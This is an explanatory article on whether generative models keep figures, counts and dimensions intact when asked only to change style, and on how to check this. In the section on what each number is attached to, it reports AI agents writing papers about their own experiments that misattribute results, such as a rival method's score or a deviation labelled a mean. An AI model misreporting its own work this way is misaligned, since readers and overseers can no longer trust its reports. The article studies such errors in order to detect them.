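# Do generative models keep numbers, counts and dimensions intact when asked only to change the style?

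## What a change of style should leave unchanged

A restyling request is an instruction to change the wording or look of something without changing its content. People give such instructions to language models, which generate text, and to image editors, which make a new picture from an existing one and a written instruction. The results usually read well or look good, but that doesn't guarantee that the facts are unchanged. When the facts are numbers, counts or dimensions, anyone who has the original can check them.

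Suppose an owner is selling a three-bedroom, 74 m² flat for £310,000. The advert has a paragraph of text and a photograph of the living room, which has two windows. The owner finds both a little cold, so they ask a chatbot for a warmer description and an image editor for a Scandinavian look.

The new text can drop adjectives, reorder sentences and turn "three-bedroom flat" into "a home with three bedrooms". The new picture can replace a leather sofa with pale wood and wool, and make the walls white. But the flat must still have 74 m², three bedrooms and a price of £310,000, and the living room must still have two windows of the same size in the same walls. The owner never asked for these details to be kept, but a human copywriter or decorator would assume they should be. An invariant is a property of the source that a restyling request gives no permission to change.

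What a change of style may alter depends on who is asking and why. For property adverts, *California AB 723* (2025) treats a photograph as digitally altered if someone has added, removed or changed furniture, flooring, walls, paint colour, floor plans or the view through a window. A new sofa is acceptable restyling, but it still counts as an alteration under this rule. The bill exempts adjustments to lighting and white balance, as well as straightening and cropping, although a tight crop can remove a window from the picture. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) used a different rule in its prompt for making hotel photographs more attractive to guests. The prompt let the model change decor, ambience and even amenities, which a guest might well consider facts about the hotel, but ended with "Keep the hotel space structure itself exactly unchanged."

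People often ask models to rework existing material. In a study of consumer ChatGPT use summarised by Harvard D3, a research institute, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two thirds of those writing messages asked the model to edit, critique or summarise existing text. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana models had produced more than 50 billion pictures by May 2026. It also groups 2.1 million conversations by topic, and the groups include room redesign, the rendering of doors and windows, and restaurant menus with prices. Neither set of figures separates out requests to change only the style.

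### The condition, formally

Let x be the source, E the edit that a model performs, and f an extractor, meaning a procedure that reads an invariant off a text or image. The edit preserves that invariant if

f(E(x)) = f(x).

If f is the procedure "find the asking price" and f(x) is £310,000 for the source text x, the warmer text passes if f also returns £310,000 for it. Most sources have several invariants, so someone has to write a list of extractors, and each one must return the same value for both texts.

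This condition is much weaker than E(x) = x, which would rule out restyling altogether. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the stricter condition. They ask an image editor to change nothing and count any change as an error. A picture of a house with two windows can fail their test because its tone shifted slightly, even if both windows are still there.

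A model that returns the picture unchanged also satisfies the weaker condition. *MatReplace* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of interior scenes in which one surface must change its material while its shape, the lighting and the rest of the room stay the same. (This is object editing, a narrower task than restyling a room.) The unedited picture, submitted as the answer, scored 1.000 for the surroundings, 0.999 for the shape, 1.000 for the lighting and 0.242 for the material. A check for invariants therefore also needs evidence that the style changed.

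The hard part is choosing an f that ignores style and nothing else. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote one for recipes, which parses ingredients into names, quantities and units. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg leaves the score unchanged, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score. Images are harder. Du and colleagues check shape with a program that estimates depth from a single image, and a new texture disturbs the estimate even when the shape is right, so a correct edit loses about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss is a false alarm, a report of change where the content is equivalent, and it comes from the depth program itself.

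Content and style are easy to separate in a chart. *Charts Are Not Images* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) treats a chart as the rendering of a specification with two parts. The content is the data, the chart type and the mapping from data to marks, and the style is the palette, fonts, gridlines and spacing. Style transfer keeps the content and replaces the style, so f returns the content. A photograph of a living room or a paragraph of an estate agent's prose has no such specification.

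### Kinds of invariant

The simplest invariant is a stated number with its unit. A change of style should preserve both the digits and the unit, because changing 74 m² to 74 square feet would shrink a flat to the size of a box room.

Many numbers come with words that set a limit or a comparison. Suppose the owner also wrote that the station is at most 5 minutes away on foot. "Exactly 5 minutes from the station" keeps the digit but turns an upper limit into an exact value, and "over 5 minutes" reverses the limit. The rewrite must preserve the inequality t ≤ 5, and a search for the character 5 would miss both errors.

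Object counts may be stated in text, as with the three bedrooms, or only shown in an image, as with the two windows. For a photograph, the extractor is a person or an object-detection program, and either must count the windows correctly even when a curtain covers half the glass.

Geometric dimensions are lengths, areas, angles and positions. A floor plan shows them to scale. A single photograph of a room generally has no scale, so the usable invariants are proportions, such as the width of a window relative to its wall or the height of the ceiling relative to the door. If an editing model moves the back wall farther away, a buyer sees a bigger room even though no written number has changed.

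A change of style should also preserve constraints that link several figures. If the owner lists the rooms at 28, 14, 12, 9 and 11 m², they add up to 74 m², and a rewrite that changes only one of them breaks the sum. Financial accounts contain many such constraints. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can verify financial statements, includes the rule that a stated change from one year to the next must equal the difference between the two years' values. A reader can check a constraint in the output without seeing the source. However, checking the sum would not catch a rewrite that swapped the areas of the 14 m² and 12 m² bedrooms.

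### Four ways to fail

Set the figures of the source beside those of the output, each with the thing it describes, and four kinds of mismatch are possible.

| Failure | In the description | In the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The floor area is missing | A bookcase stands where one window was |
| Alteration | 74 m² has become 47 m² | The windows now reach the floor |
| Addition | "Built in 1932", a date the owner never gave | A third window |
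| Binding error | "A 74 m² living room" | Two windows, one of them in the wrong wall |

In a text, an addition is a number that the source does not contain. In a binding error, the model keeps the number but attaches it to the wrong thing.

The first three appear in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022), which sorts the errors in simplified texts into deletion, substitution and insertion. One of its made-up examples changes a shelter's 100 cats and 200 dogs to 200 cats and 200 dogs. Every numeral in the second version occurs in the first, so a search for new numerals finds nothing. Binding errors would count as substitution in this scheme, but they should have a separate name because even a complete list of surviving numerals cannot reveal them. *Benford's Curse* (2025) classes miscounting, wrong reproduction, inappropriate substitution and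 fabricated values as numerical hallucination, which leaves out omitted numbers.

How much an omission matters depends on the task. In news stories that professionals had rewritten for the simplest reading level, Devaraj and colleagues' annotators found a non-trivial deletion in about 84% of test sentences, an insertion in 31% and a substitution in under 5%. Many of those deletions are acceptable because simplifying a text allows some detail to be dropped, but a model asked only to make prose warmer should keep details such as the price.

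Additions are perhaps the least expected of the four, since nobody asked for more information. Models seem to add details that are typical of the new style. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had language models rewrite patients' own accounts in something close to a clinician's voice, at a little under two thirds of the length. The models filled gaps with details that clinical case descriptions normally contain, such as a numeric age. Depending on the model, 5% to 39% of rewrites contained invented details, and each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Because these rewrites also shortened the text, the rates do not carry over to pure restyling, but the mechanism plausibly does. Property adverts usually give the year of construction and the minutes to the station, so a model trained on thousands of them may add these details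 when the original text lacks them.

Image editors produce the same kinds of fault. Du and colleagues show an editor that turned a rectangular fireplace into an arched portal when asked to change only its material, and *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an edit that moved an elephant it should have left in place. Real property adverts also contain plenty of suspicious pictures. *AI-enhanced property photos raise transparency concerns* (Loc, 2026) describes British agents' images with lawns that do not exist, and TechRadar's *Think you can trust the photos on Rightmove?* reports complaints about photos showing structural changes that the actual homes lack. An invented lawn would be a failure of restyling only if the editor added it unasked, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether the agent requested it.

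### Why preservation is not automatic

In most systems nothing edits the original at all. The model makes another one.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and picks one. A price such as £310,000 typically takes several tokens, so when the model reaches the price in the warmer description, it has to predict it again, one token at a time. The source is in the prompt, so the right digits are normally by far the most likely continuation, but they are not guaranteed. If each of 40 figures in a document has a 0.999 probability of being reproduced correctly, independently of the others, the probability that all 40 are correct is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 0.96. About one document in 25 would then contain a wrong figure. Real errors need not be independent,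 so this is only a rough estimate.

Much of this regeneration is unnecessary. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) examined 154 short text edits and 328 bug fixes in code, and calculated that a program could have copied 74% to 98% of the tokens in the correct output, depending on the collection, as whole lines from the input. Regenerating those tokens is slow and leaves the model "free to drift on tokens that should have been fixed". With the method of *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), the model marks a span and emits only the replacement, while *TimpaTeks* (2026) regenerates selected words and keeps every other token unchanged. Copying whole lines works less well for restyling, because a warmer tone changes nearly every sentence, including the ones that hold the figures, and may leave no whole line to copy.

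The procedure has more stages for images. An encoder compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers. A network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a new grid that fits both the original image and the instruction, and a decoder expands that grid into pixels. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpotEdit* that mainstream editors such as FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit rebuild the entire image this way even when the request concerns one small region.

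Wang and colleagues measured the effects of compression and the generating network separately over ten rounds of requests for no change. Compression discards detail, but the loss it added was fairly stable, and the generating network caused most of the drift in colour, tone and overall structure. Better compression alone would therefore not keep the room as it was. Some methods use a mask to protect part of the picture, but restyling benefits least from this. *DirectEdit* (2026) masks the target object for a local edit, but for a global edit such as style transfer it treats the whole image as editable, including the windows.

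People who depend on the figures therefore tend to state explicitly what must not change. For *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), researchers told a model to paraphrase mathematics problems while keeping every number and without adding or removing constraints or units. They then compared the numerals in each paraphrase with those in the original and repeated the request if they didn't match. A comparison like this, made by fixed rules and without a model's judgment, is called a deterministic check.

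### What a reader can check without judging the rest

Anyone can check whether 74, three and £310,000 appear in both the original and the restyled text, or count two items, but descriptive claims are harder to verify. A buyer cannot tell from a warm paragraph whether the street is really quiet. An agency with 400 adverts to restyle might be able to find out, but has no time to. Laban and colleagues note that people who delegate work to a language model may lack the expertise or time to review it. Distance can also make checking difficult. *Looking to rent somewhere?* (Butcher, 2026) describes a couple who had to do almost all their London flat-hunting remotely, from photographs.

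They do need both versions, because one side of the equation is f(x). A buyer normally sees only E(x), but California agents must disclose the alteration and provide the unedited photograph for comparison, according to The Real Deal's *AB 723 takes effect cracking down on fake listing photos* (2026).

Such a check helps someone who cannot judge the whole output by catching the errors it looks for, and a wrong price is a serious error. It would be much more useful if models that keep the figures also tended to keep everything else, because checking three numbers and a window count could then replace a review that nobody has the time or skill to carry out. But the two kinds of error might not occur together, since a system could copy every digit by a special rule and still make up the quiet street.

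## How to check whether the figures in a text have survived

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot to put this made-up sentence into friendlier language for patients:

"The trial enrolled 1,240 patients; 12.5% of the 620 treated and 18% of the 620 untreated relapsed within 24 months."

To check the figures after a rewrite, a program extracts the numerals from both texts, converts them to a common format, matches the two lists, and tests whether each number still describes the same thing.

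General measures of text similarity are no substitute for checking the figures themselves. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models describe time series, calls the standard measures "number-blind". A rewrite that changes 12.5% to 21.5% differs from the trial sentence in one word out of twenty, so a score based on shared words barely changes.

### Extracting the numerals

The simplest extractor is a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used one to compare scientific abstracts with versions that 23 language models had rewritten through a bullet-point summary. The pattern matches a run of digits, with or without grouping commas, a decimal part and a percent sign, unless the run begins right after a letter or another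 digit, as the 2 in CO2 does. The program then deletes the commas and counts duplicates once. For the trial sentence it returns {1240, 12.5%, 620, 18%, 24}.

This pattern ignores minus signs, numbers written as words, and units, so 24 months and 24 years both come out as 24. It also picks up digits that aren't quantities, such as the 19 in COVID-19, and splits 1 240, written with a space, into 1 and 240.

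More elaborate extractors return a value with its unit. Quantulum3, one of the open-source tools that *CQE* (2023) reviews, finds quantities with regular expressions and looks up their units in a dictionary. Microsoft's Recognizers-Text has separate models for percentages, ages, currencies, dimensions and temperatures, but none for counts, such as the number of patients.

Language models can also extract figures, and they handle number words better, but two extractors may read the same text differently. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, scored model-written explanations of Formula 1 race strategy with a rule-based extractor and again with a language model. The two methods ranked the systems similarly (a rank correlation of 0.80), but their scores for individual explanations correlated at only 0.50. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used two models from different companies,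 each of which listed the checkable numerical statements in a scientific paper and quoted at least eight consecutive words around each number. A program kept only the statements on which both models agreed, which removes invented entries but also loses any figure that one model missed.

Some checkers deliberately skip certain numbers. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a check for papers that AI agents write from experimental data, which ignores bare integers below 10 because most of them are counts and section numbers. In the property advert, that rule would leave the number of bedrooms, three, unchecked.

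### Normalising separators, units and number words

A patient leaflet might well say "one in eight" for 12.5% and "two years" for 24 months. The facts are the same, but neither phrase contains a numeral from the source. Nakajima and Mizuno's exact comparison even counts 0.37 as lost when the rewrite has 37%.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a protocol for linking each number in a model's answer to its source, defines several looser rules. With v for the source's value and w for the output's, after conversion to the same unit, they are:

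- exact: w = v
- rounded: v and w are equal after rounding to d decimal places
- alias: w × s = v for an approved scale s, such as 1,000 for "thousand" or "K"
- tolerance: |w − v| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v|), where δ is an absolute margin and ρ a relative one

Number words need a separate list. A program that converts every "one" to 1 will wrongly find a figure in "one might expect". It must also read "one in eight" as a single phrase, or it will extract a 1 and an 8. The meaning of a separator depends on the language. In German, 1.240 means one thousand two hundred and forty.

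A checker needs a conversion table to compare figures given in different units. The recipe parser of Laban and colleagues has one, so it treats 0.2 kg and 200 g as equal. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested a checker without one on 1,500 summary sentences, based on sentences from biomedical, materials-science and computer-science papers. A language model wrote these summaries on instruction, some correct and some with a specified kind of mistake, so the collection can't show how often models make such mistakes unprompted.

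Each summary has one of five labels:

- correct
- unit error, where the new unit measures a different kind of quantity, as when 12 nM becomes 12 mg/mL
- scale error, where the value is off by a factor of ten or more
- relation error, which covers reversed comparisons, numbers attached to the wrong thing and smaller changes of value
- unsupported, for an added claim such as "the highest ever reported"

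Two language models assigned the labels and a third settled their disagreements. A human who labelled 50 of the sentences agreed on 47.

Zhang fine-tuned a small language model on this collection, and it scored an average of 0.899 out of 1 across the five labels. But when Zhang converted the quantities in correct summaries to equivalent units, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 36.5%. The model rejected 115 of the 181 rewrites and labelled 99 of those as scale errors. It had apparently learned to flag large changes in the digits without accounting for the change of unit.

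A symbolic checker, which applies fixed rules and uses no language model, should be able to check figures easily. Zhang's version extracts quantities with Quantulum3, standardises the units and pairs each quantity in the summary with one in the source. It reports a unit error if the physical dimensions differ and a scale error if the values differ at least tenfold, unless they agree within 1% after conversion. It also has separate rules for detecting reversed comparison words, swapped entities and phrases that signal an unsupported claim.

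On its own, this checker scored only 0.537 across the five labels and 48.1% on the equivalent rewrites. The conversion is trivial, so the errors presumably come from faulty extraction or pairing, or from the list of signal phrases. The published algorithm has no numerical test for changes smaller than tenfold, so it could miss a change from 12.5% to 15%.

The conversion rules were more useful for producing training examples. Zhang ran them in reverse to restate correct summaries in other units, which added about 155 examples to each training run. The retrained model got 98.2% of the equivalent rewrites right, but its overall score rose only from 0.899 to 0.902. The same code produced the training examples and the test, so the 98.2% is mainly evidence that the model had learned those particular conversions. Some improvement carried over to 206 scientific claims from another collection, where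 the score rose from 0.791 to 0.828. Feeding the symbolic checker's verdicts to the model, or combining the two at run time, didn't help.

### Matching the two lists

Let A be the set of distinct numerals in the source and B the set in the output. Numeral retention, also called recall, is the share of the source's numerals that reappear, and precision is the share of the output's numerals that occur in the source:

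retention = |A ∩ B| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ B| / |B|

If the leaflet has "one in eight" and "two years" but is otherwise unchanged, B is {1240, 620, 18%}. Every fact is intact, but exact retention is 3/5; with normalisation it is 5/5.

Retention is undefined for a source without numerals. Nakajima and Mizuno set it to 1 for these sources, which make up 32.3% of their abstracts. A model that deleted every numeral would therefore still average 0.32 on their scale, while the models they tested averaged between 0.75 and 0.90.

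A text can score high on precision by leaving figures out. A leaflet that said only "The trial enrolled 1,240 patients" would have perfect precision and a retention of 1/5. Santillana found an example in Formula 1 explanations that models wrote from race data. In Portuguese, the model grok-4.3 had the highest precision (0.89) but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts (its recall). It came last on F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Measuring recall requires a complete list of what should appear. Many writing tasks have no such list, but in restyling the source provides one, because everything in it should still be there.

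Sets hide repeated numbers. The trial sentence contains 620 twice, so a rewrite with "620 treated" and "1,240 untreated" has exactly the same set of numerals as the original, and both scores are 1. A multiset, which records how often each value occurs, catches this. If a(v) and b(v) are the number of times that value v occurs in the source and the output, then

retention = Σ min(a(v), b(v)) / Σ a(v)

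precision = Σ min(a(v), b(v)) / Σ b(v)

and both come to 5/6. But counting repeats also penalises harmless economy. A rewrite that mentions "620 patients in each group" once has a multiset retention of 5/6 too.

Tolerances need care for the same reason. With a relative margin of 5%, anything from 11.9% to 13.1% matches 12.5%, and a trial of 1,300 patients matches one of 1,240. Nothing in a request for friendlier wording allows either change. Relative margins also depend on the unit: after conversion to kelvin, 95 °C and 98 °C are less than 1% apart. Nguyen and Bagci use a stricter rule based on the precision of the printed number. If the data give r and the text prints v with d decimals, the number passes only if

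|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

so 12.9% fails against a true value of 12.5%.

An added figure lowers precision even when it is correct. Suppose the chatbot adds that the treatment brought "a 31% relative reduction" in relapses. Precision falls to 5/6 because 31% isn't in the source. But the figure is correct, since (18 − 12.5)/18 is 0.306. Searching the source can't distinguish it from an invented 35%, because neither figure appears there.

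Recalculation can catch a wrong figure. In Nguyen and Bagci's system, the agent that writes a number must also supply short code that computes it from the raw data, and a program runs the code and applies the rule above. For the trial, the result is 30.56, which is within half a point of 31 but not of 30. But the program doesn't check whether the code computes what the sentence describes. If the code divided by 12.5 instead of 18, it would return 44, and the program would accept "a 44% relative reduction."

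*EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that writes summaries of epidemic projections, uses a language model to judge whether changed figures are acceptable. This model may accept 5% for 4.8%, "16.6% reduction" for −16.6%, and a difference calculated from two values in the source. In a restyling task, the user asked only for different wording, so it is up to them whether the text should include a new figure, even a correct one.

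Checking the arithmetic in the output can also reveal errors, even without the source. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* has fixed functions for eleven kinds of check, such as totals, ratios and percentages of a stated quantity. In the trial sentence, the two groups of 620 must add up to 1,240, so a total of 1,420 would be visibly wrong. The source sentence also has a fault, because 12.5% of 620 is 77.5 patients, whereas 77 patients would be 12.4% and 78 would be 12.6%. A faithful rewrite keeps the 12.5%. If a model "corrects" it without saying so, the comparison with the source should flag the change, because the hospital needs to know and only the trial's records can settle which figure is right.

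### What each number is attached to

If a model swaps the two percentages, so that 18% of the treated and 12.5% of the untreated relapsed, the output still has the same numerals, each as often as before. It passes every test described so far, even though the treatment now seems to cause relapses.

This kind of error is common in at least one setting. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, a task of reporting results rather than restyling text. Human annotators checked 211 reported results against the agents' files and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files, but as something else, such as a rival method's result or a standard deviation that the paper called a mean. Checking only whether a number appeared in the files missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.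 Those files hold thousands of values, so a chance match is much more likely than in a single source sentence, but a check for presence alone would miss a swap in either.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker compares the words around a number with the labels around each candidate in the files. If C is the set of words near the reported number and E the set near the candidate, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

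The checker then repeats the search with decoys, which are numbers slightly different from the reported one (0.4573 instead of 0.4583, for example). It certifies the reported number only if that number scores above a threshold and higher than every decoy. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were properly supported, but it certified only about a third of all the supported results. Most of the uncertified results were also properly supported, so a missing certificate is no evidence of an error.

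Even this method would probably miss the swap in the trial sentence. It takes its context from the 160 characters around a number, and the whole sentence has only 115, so both percentages have the same neighbouring words. To catch the swap, a program has to connect each number to what it measures and for whom, as in (12.5%, relapse, treated) and (18%, relapse, untreated). The swapped version contains neither of these triples. Extracting them from ordinary prose is the hard part, particularly if the rewrite replaces "treated" with "people who took the drug". Zhang's symbolic checker has a test for swapped entities, and it did worst on relation errors, scoring 0.358.

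A language model handles paraphrase better than a rule-based checker but accepts too many wrong results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators had, and it recognised 95% of the supported results but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Combining the two methods worked best, as 51 of the 52 results that both accepted were right.

Words that set a limit need checking as well, since "within 24 months" and "after 24 months" contain the same number. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, altered the numbers in true claims and asked models to judge the claims against evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro, a strong model at the time, rejected 74.0% of the claims that had become false. It rejected 90% of those with a randomly replaced number but only 17% of those with the number blanked out, which suggests that a model judge may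 overlook omissions. A smaller model trained only on unaltered claims rejected fewer than 13% of the false claims.

Training on altered claims raised the smaller model's result to about 98%, but the model then treated "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million". It had learned to match numbers that are close, even when the claim depends on an inequality. A checker should therefore extract words such as "within", "at least" or "more than" as part of the quantity and compare them separately from the number.

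### Scoring quantities separately

A single score for factual accuracy can hide a wrong number when the names are correct. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a Composite Hallucination Index for summaries, with separate scores for named entities (E), relations between them (R) and quantities (Q). The index is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/E + 1/R + 1/Q), so one low score pulls it down. The separate scores are meant to reveal errors such as a summary that has the right company and revenue but gives its growth as 18% instead of the source's 12%.

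The quantity score counts a number as matched if it equals another number after normalisation, is within 5% of it, can be calculated from other figures or refers to the same date. The program records each number's noun phrase but uses it only to choose between several matches. In the swapped trial sentence, each percentage has exactly one match, so the score doesn't change.

The scale is odd, too. The formula compares the source, a human-written reference summary and the output, and computes five overlap measures between 0 and 1. Two of them count as good and three as bad:

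Q = (e^g₁ + e^g₂) / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + e^b₁ + e^b₂ + e^b₃)

Restyling has no reference summary, but the source text can be used instead. A restyled text that keeps every figure then scores about 0.50, and one in which every figure is new scores about 0.30. The published formula can't exceed 2e/(2e + 3), or about 0.64, so it is inconsistent with the paper's worked examples, one of which has a quantity score of 0.95.

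Katwe and colleagues tested the index on SummEval, a collection of 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, which people had rated for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. They averaged the scores for each system and found that the rank correlation with the overall human rating was 0.66 for the composite and 0.39 for the quantity score. The correlations with consistency, the rating closest to factual accuracy, were only 0.25 and 0.07.

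For individual summaries, both scores had a correlation of about 0.08 with consistency. The raters gave 81.6% of the summaries full marks for consistency. This left little variation to predict, but MiniCheck, a model that tests whether the source supports each sentence, still reached 0.38 on the same summaries. None of the four ratings was specifically about numbers. The index may help to rank summarising systems, but the evidence doesn't support using it to decide whether a particular leaflet has kept its figures.

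### What each level of checking catches

The table applies four levels of checking to rewrites of the trial sentence. Each level includes the improvements of the columns to its left.

| Rewrite | Distinct numerals | Repeats counted | Units and words normalised | Attachments compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One in eight" and "two years" (correct) | False alarm | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| "1,240 untreated" for "620 untreated" | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
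| "24 years" for "24 months" | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The two percentages swapped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "After 24 months" for "within 24 months" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if limits are extracted |
| "31% relative reduction" added (correct) | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

Comparing numerals takes a few lines of code and works on any text. Its false alarms come mostly from legitimate changes of notation. Normalisation removes many of these, but someone has to maintain lists of units and number words for each language, and every tolerance lets some real changes through. Checking what each number refers to needs a parser or a language model, which will itself raise some false alarms and miss some real changes. Recalculation would show that the added 31% is correct. It takes under a second for most papers in Nguyen and Bagci's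 system, but someone must first supply the right formula.

A hospital that worries about swaps has to check what each figure is attached to in every leaflet, including those with perfect retention and precision. Running this check only where the quicker comparison flags a problem saves work on "one in eight", but it misses the swapped percentages because the quicker comparison does not flag them.

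## What happens to figures in a single rewrite

Nakajima and Mizuno ran the comparison described above on 91,953 rewritten scientific abstracts. They were studying whether software can detect machine-written text, and they counted numerals only to check that the rewrites had kept the original content. But 23 language model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, each rewrote the same 4,000 abstracts, so the counts can be used to compare models across three years.

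The abstracts appeared in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, with 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences. Fourteen of the model versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba. Mean numeral retention ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer, both made by Meta. The median was 1 for every version, so at least half of each version's rewrites kept every numeral.

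The scoring makes these rewrites look more faithful than they were, but the task also gave the models more chances to lose numbers than a simple request for a new style would.

### What the averages include

About a third of the abstracts contain no numerals and scored 1 automatically. If m is the reported mean and r is the mean for the 2,707 abstracts that do contain numerals, then

m = 0.323 × 1 + 0.677 × r

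and r comes to 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for Muse-Glimmer. An abstract with numerals therefore lost 37% of them on average with the first model and 14% with the second.

The median is even less informative. The 32.3% of abstracts without numerals score 1 whatever the model does, so the median reaches 1 once another 17.7% keep all their numerals. That 17.7% is only 26% of the abstracts with numerals, so a model could drop a numeral from nearly three quarters of them and still have a median of 1. For Llama 4 Maverick, between 37% and 74% of the abstracts with numerals lost at least one. The share can't be below 37%, because an abstract can't lose more than all of its numerals.

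Abstracts with numerals have a median of only two distinct ones, so losing one often halves an abstract's score. The mean also gives every abstract the same weight, so it can be higher or lower than the share of all numerals kept. If one abstract keeps its only numeral and another keeps six out of nine, the mean is 0.83, although only seven of the ten numerals were kept.

Exact matching lowers the mean by counting harmless changes of notation as losses. For example, changing "200 mA cm−2" to "200 mA/cm2" would count as losing the 2, because the pattern doesn't match digits that follow a letter. Matching also raises the mean a little, since a numeral counts as retained wherever it appears in the rewrite.

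The prompts probably matter more than any of this. The first asked the model to reduce the abstract to bullet points. The second supplied only those bullet points and asked for a full abstract, so the model could restore a missing number only by guessing it correctly. If both steps lost numerals at the same rate, a final retention of 0.63 would mean each step kept about 79% of them, and 0.86 would mean about 93%.

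Nakajima and Mizuno's second prompt also included the journal's advice to use no more than 250 words and explain the major contributions to the general reader. A careful human writer might well leave out a confidence interval under those instructions. Lack of space doesn't explain most of the losses, though, because 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than the originals. Llama 4 Maverick, which kept the fewest numerals, did write the shortest abstracts, averaging 90% of the original length.

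The same study counted capitalised terms as a rough measure of whether names and acronyms were kept. Mean retention of these terms ranged from 0.704 to 0.870. Excluding abstracts with no such terms, the range was about 0.66 to 0.85, almost the same as for numerals. The models apparently lost numbers about as often as other specific details. That would make sense if most of the lost numerals were left out of the bullet points and few were miscopied.

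A general similarity score would not have revealed most of this. Nakajima and Mizuno used a model to score how close each rewrite was in meaning to its original. Unrelated abstracts score about 0.11 on this measure, while the average for rewrites was between 0.90 and 0.95 for every version.

### Dropped, altered and added figures

Retention doesn't distinguish a missing number from a wrong one. If a source has four numerals, a rewrite that leaves out "24 months" and a rewrite that changes it to "42 months" both score 3/4. Precision would be 1 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. Nakajima and Mizuno measured only retention, so their counts also leave out any figures the models added.

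Two people compared 80 of the rewrites, covering 40 abstracts, with the originals. Half were by GPT-5 and half by Llama 4 Maverick, and the readers did not know which model had written which. Both noted that specific details had disappeared, a category that includes numbers, method names and species. One also noted content that the models had added as if it were fact, including procedures, parameters and numbers. One rewrite described a titration that the original did not mention.

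The raters, one of whom was the study's first author, noted recurring patterns but didn't count errors. Their notes are good evidence that models drop and add details, but not of how often. In a separate count of punctuation, Llama 4 Maverick used fewer opening parentheses than the original in 25 of its 40 rewrites, and GPT-5 did so in 16 of 40. Some numbers may have been lost this way, because abstracts often give sample sizes and intervals in parentheses, although abbreviations appear there too.

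Two other prompts in the study are much closer to restyling. One was "Rewrite this paragraph in an academic language" and the other was "Improve the clarity and coherence of my writing". With both, the models worked directly from the original text, although the prompts also included the journal's advice about length and readers. Each of the 23 versions rewrote 500 abstracts with each prompt, for about 23,000 rewrites in total.

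Nakajima and Mizuno used these texts to test detectors and report detection rates, not numeral retention. The typical detector caught 88.1% of the rewrites from the first prompt and 75.9% from the second, compared with 97.3% for the two-step procedure on the same number of abstracts. Presumably one-step rewrites are harder to detect because they stay closer to the human original. If so, they probably also keep more of the numerals, and retention for these models would be higher than the 0.63 to 0.86 above. Running the same regular expression on the texts would test this.

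### How human editors treat numbers

Human editors also change the numbers in a text if their job goes beyond style. For *CaTS-Bench*, two of its authors edited time-series captions that four language models had drafted, producing a test set of 1,746. They varied the phrasing but also removed speculation and made sure the captions included maxima, minima, averages and percentage changes where relevant.

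*CaTS-Bench* compares the numerals before and after editing with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared numerals by the number of distinct numerals in either text:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The table gives this overlap for six of the ten subjects. The word error rate is the number of words the editors inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the text.

| Subject | Word error rate | Change in length (tokens) | Numeral overlap |
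|---|---|---|---|
| Road injuries | 0.132 | +2.7 | 0.862 |
| Demography | 0.504 | +4.7 | 0.956 |
| Agriculture | 0.663 | +7.6 | 0.892 |
| Calorie consumption | 0.885 | +26.9 | 0.618 |
| Walmart sales | 0.939 | +21.2 | 0.329 |
| Border crossings | 0.944 | +28.0 | 0.509 |

The average overlap for all ten subjects was 0.736. This isn't comparable with Llama 4 Maverick's retention of 0.748, because adding numerals lowers overlap but not retention. An editor who keeps all six numerals and adds two has a retention of 1 but an overlap of 6/8. Overlap can't exceed retention, so the editors kept at least 73.6% of the numerals on average. They may have kept far more, especially in the subjects where they added 20 or more tokens per caption.

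Extensive rewording didn't always affect the numbers. In the demography captions, the editors made about one change for every two words, yet the overlap was 0.956. The overlap was much lower where they also added a lot of text. Few of the changes are likely to have corrected wrong figures, because a manual check of about 2,900 claims in captions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four drafting models, found 98.6% correct.

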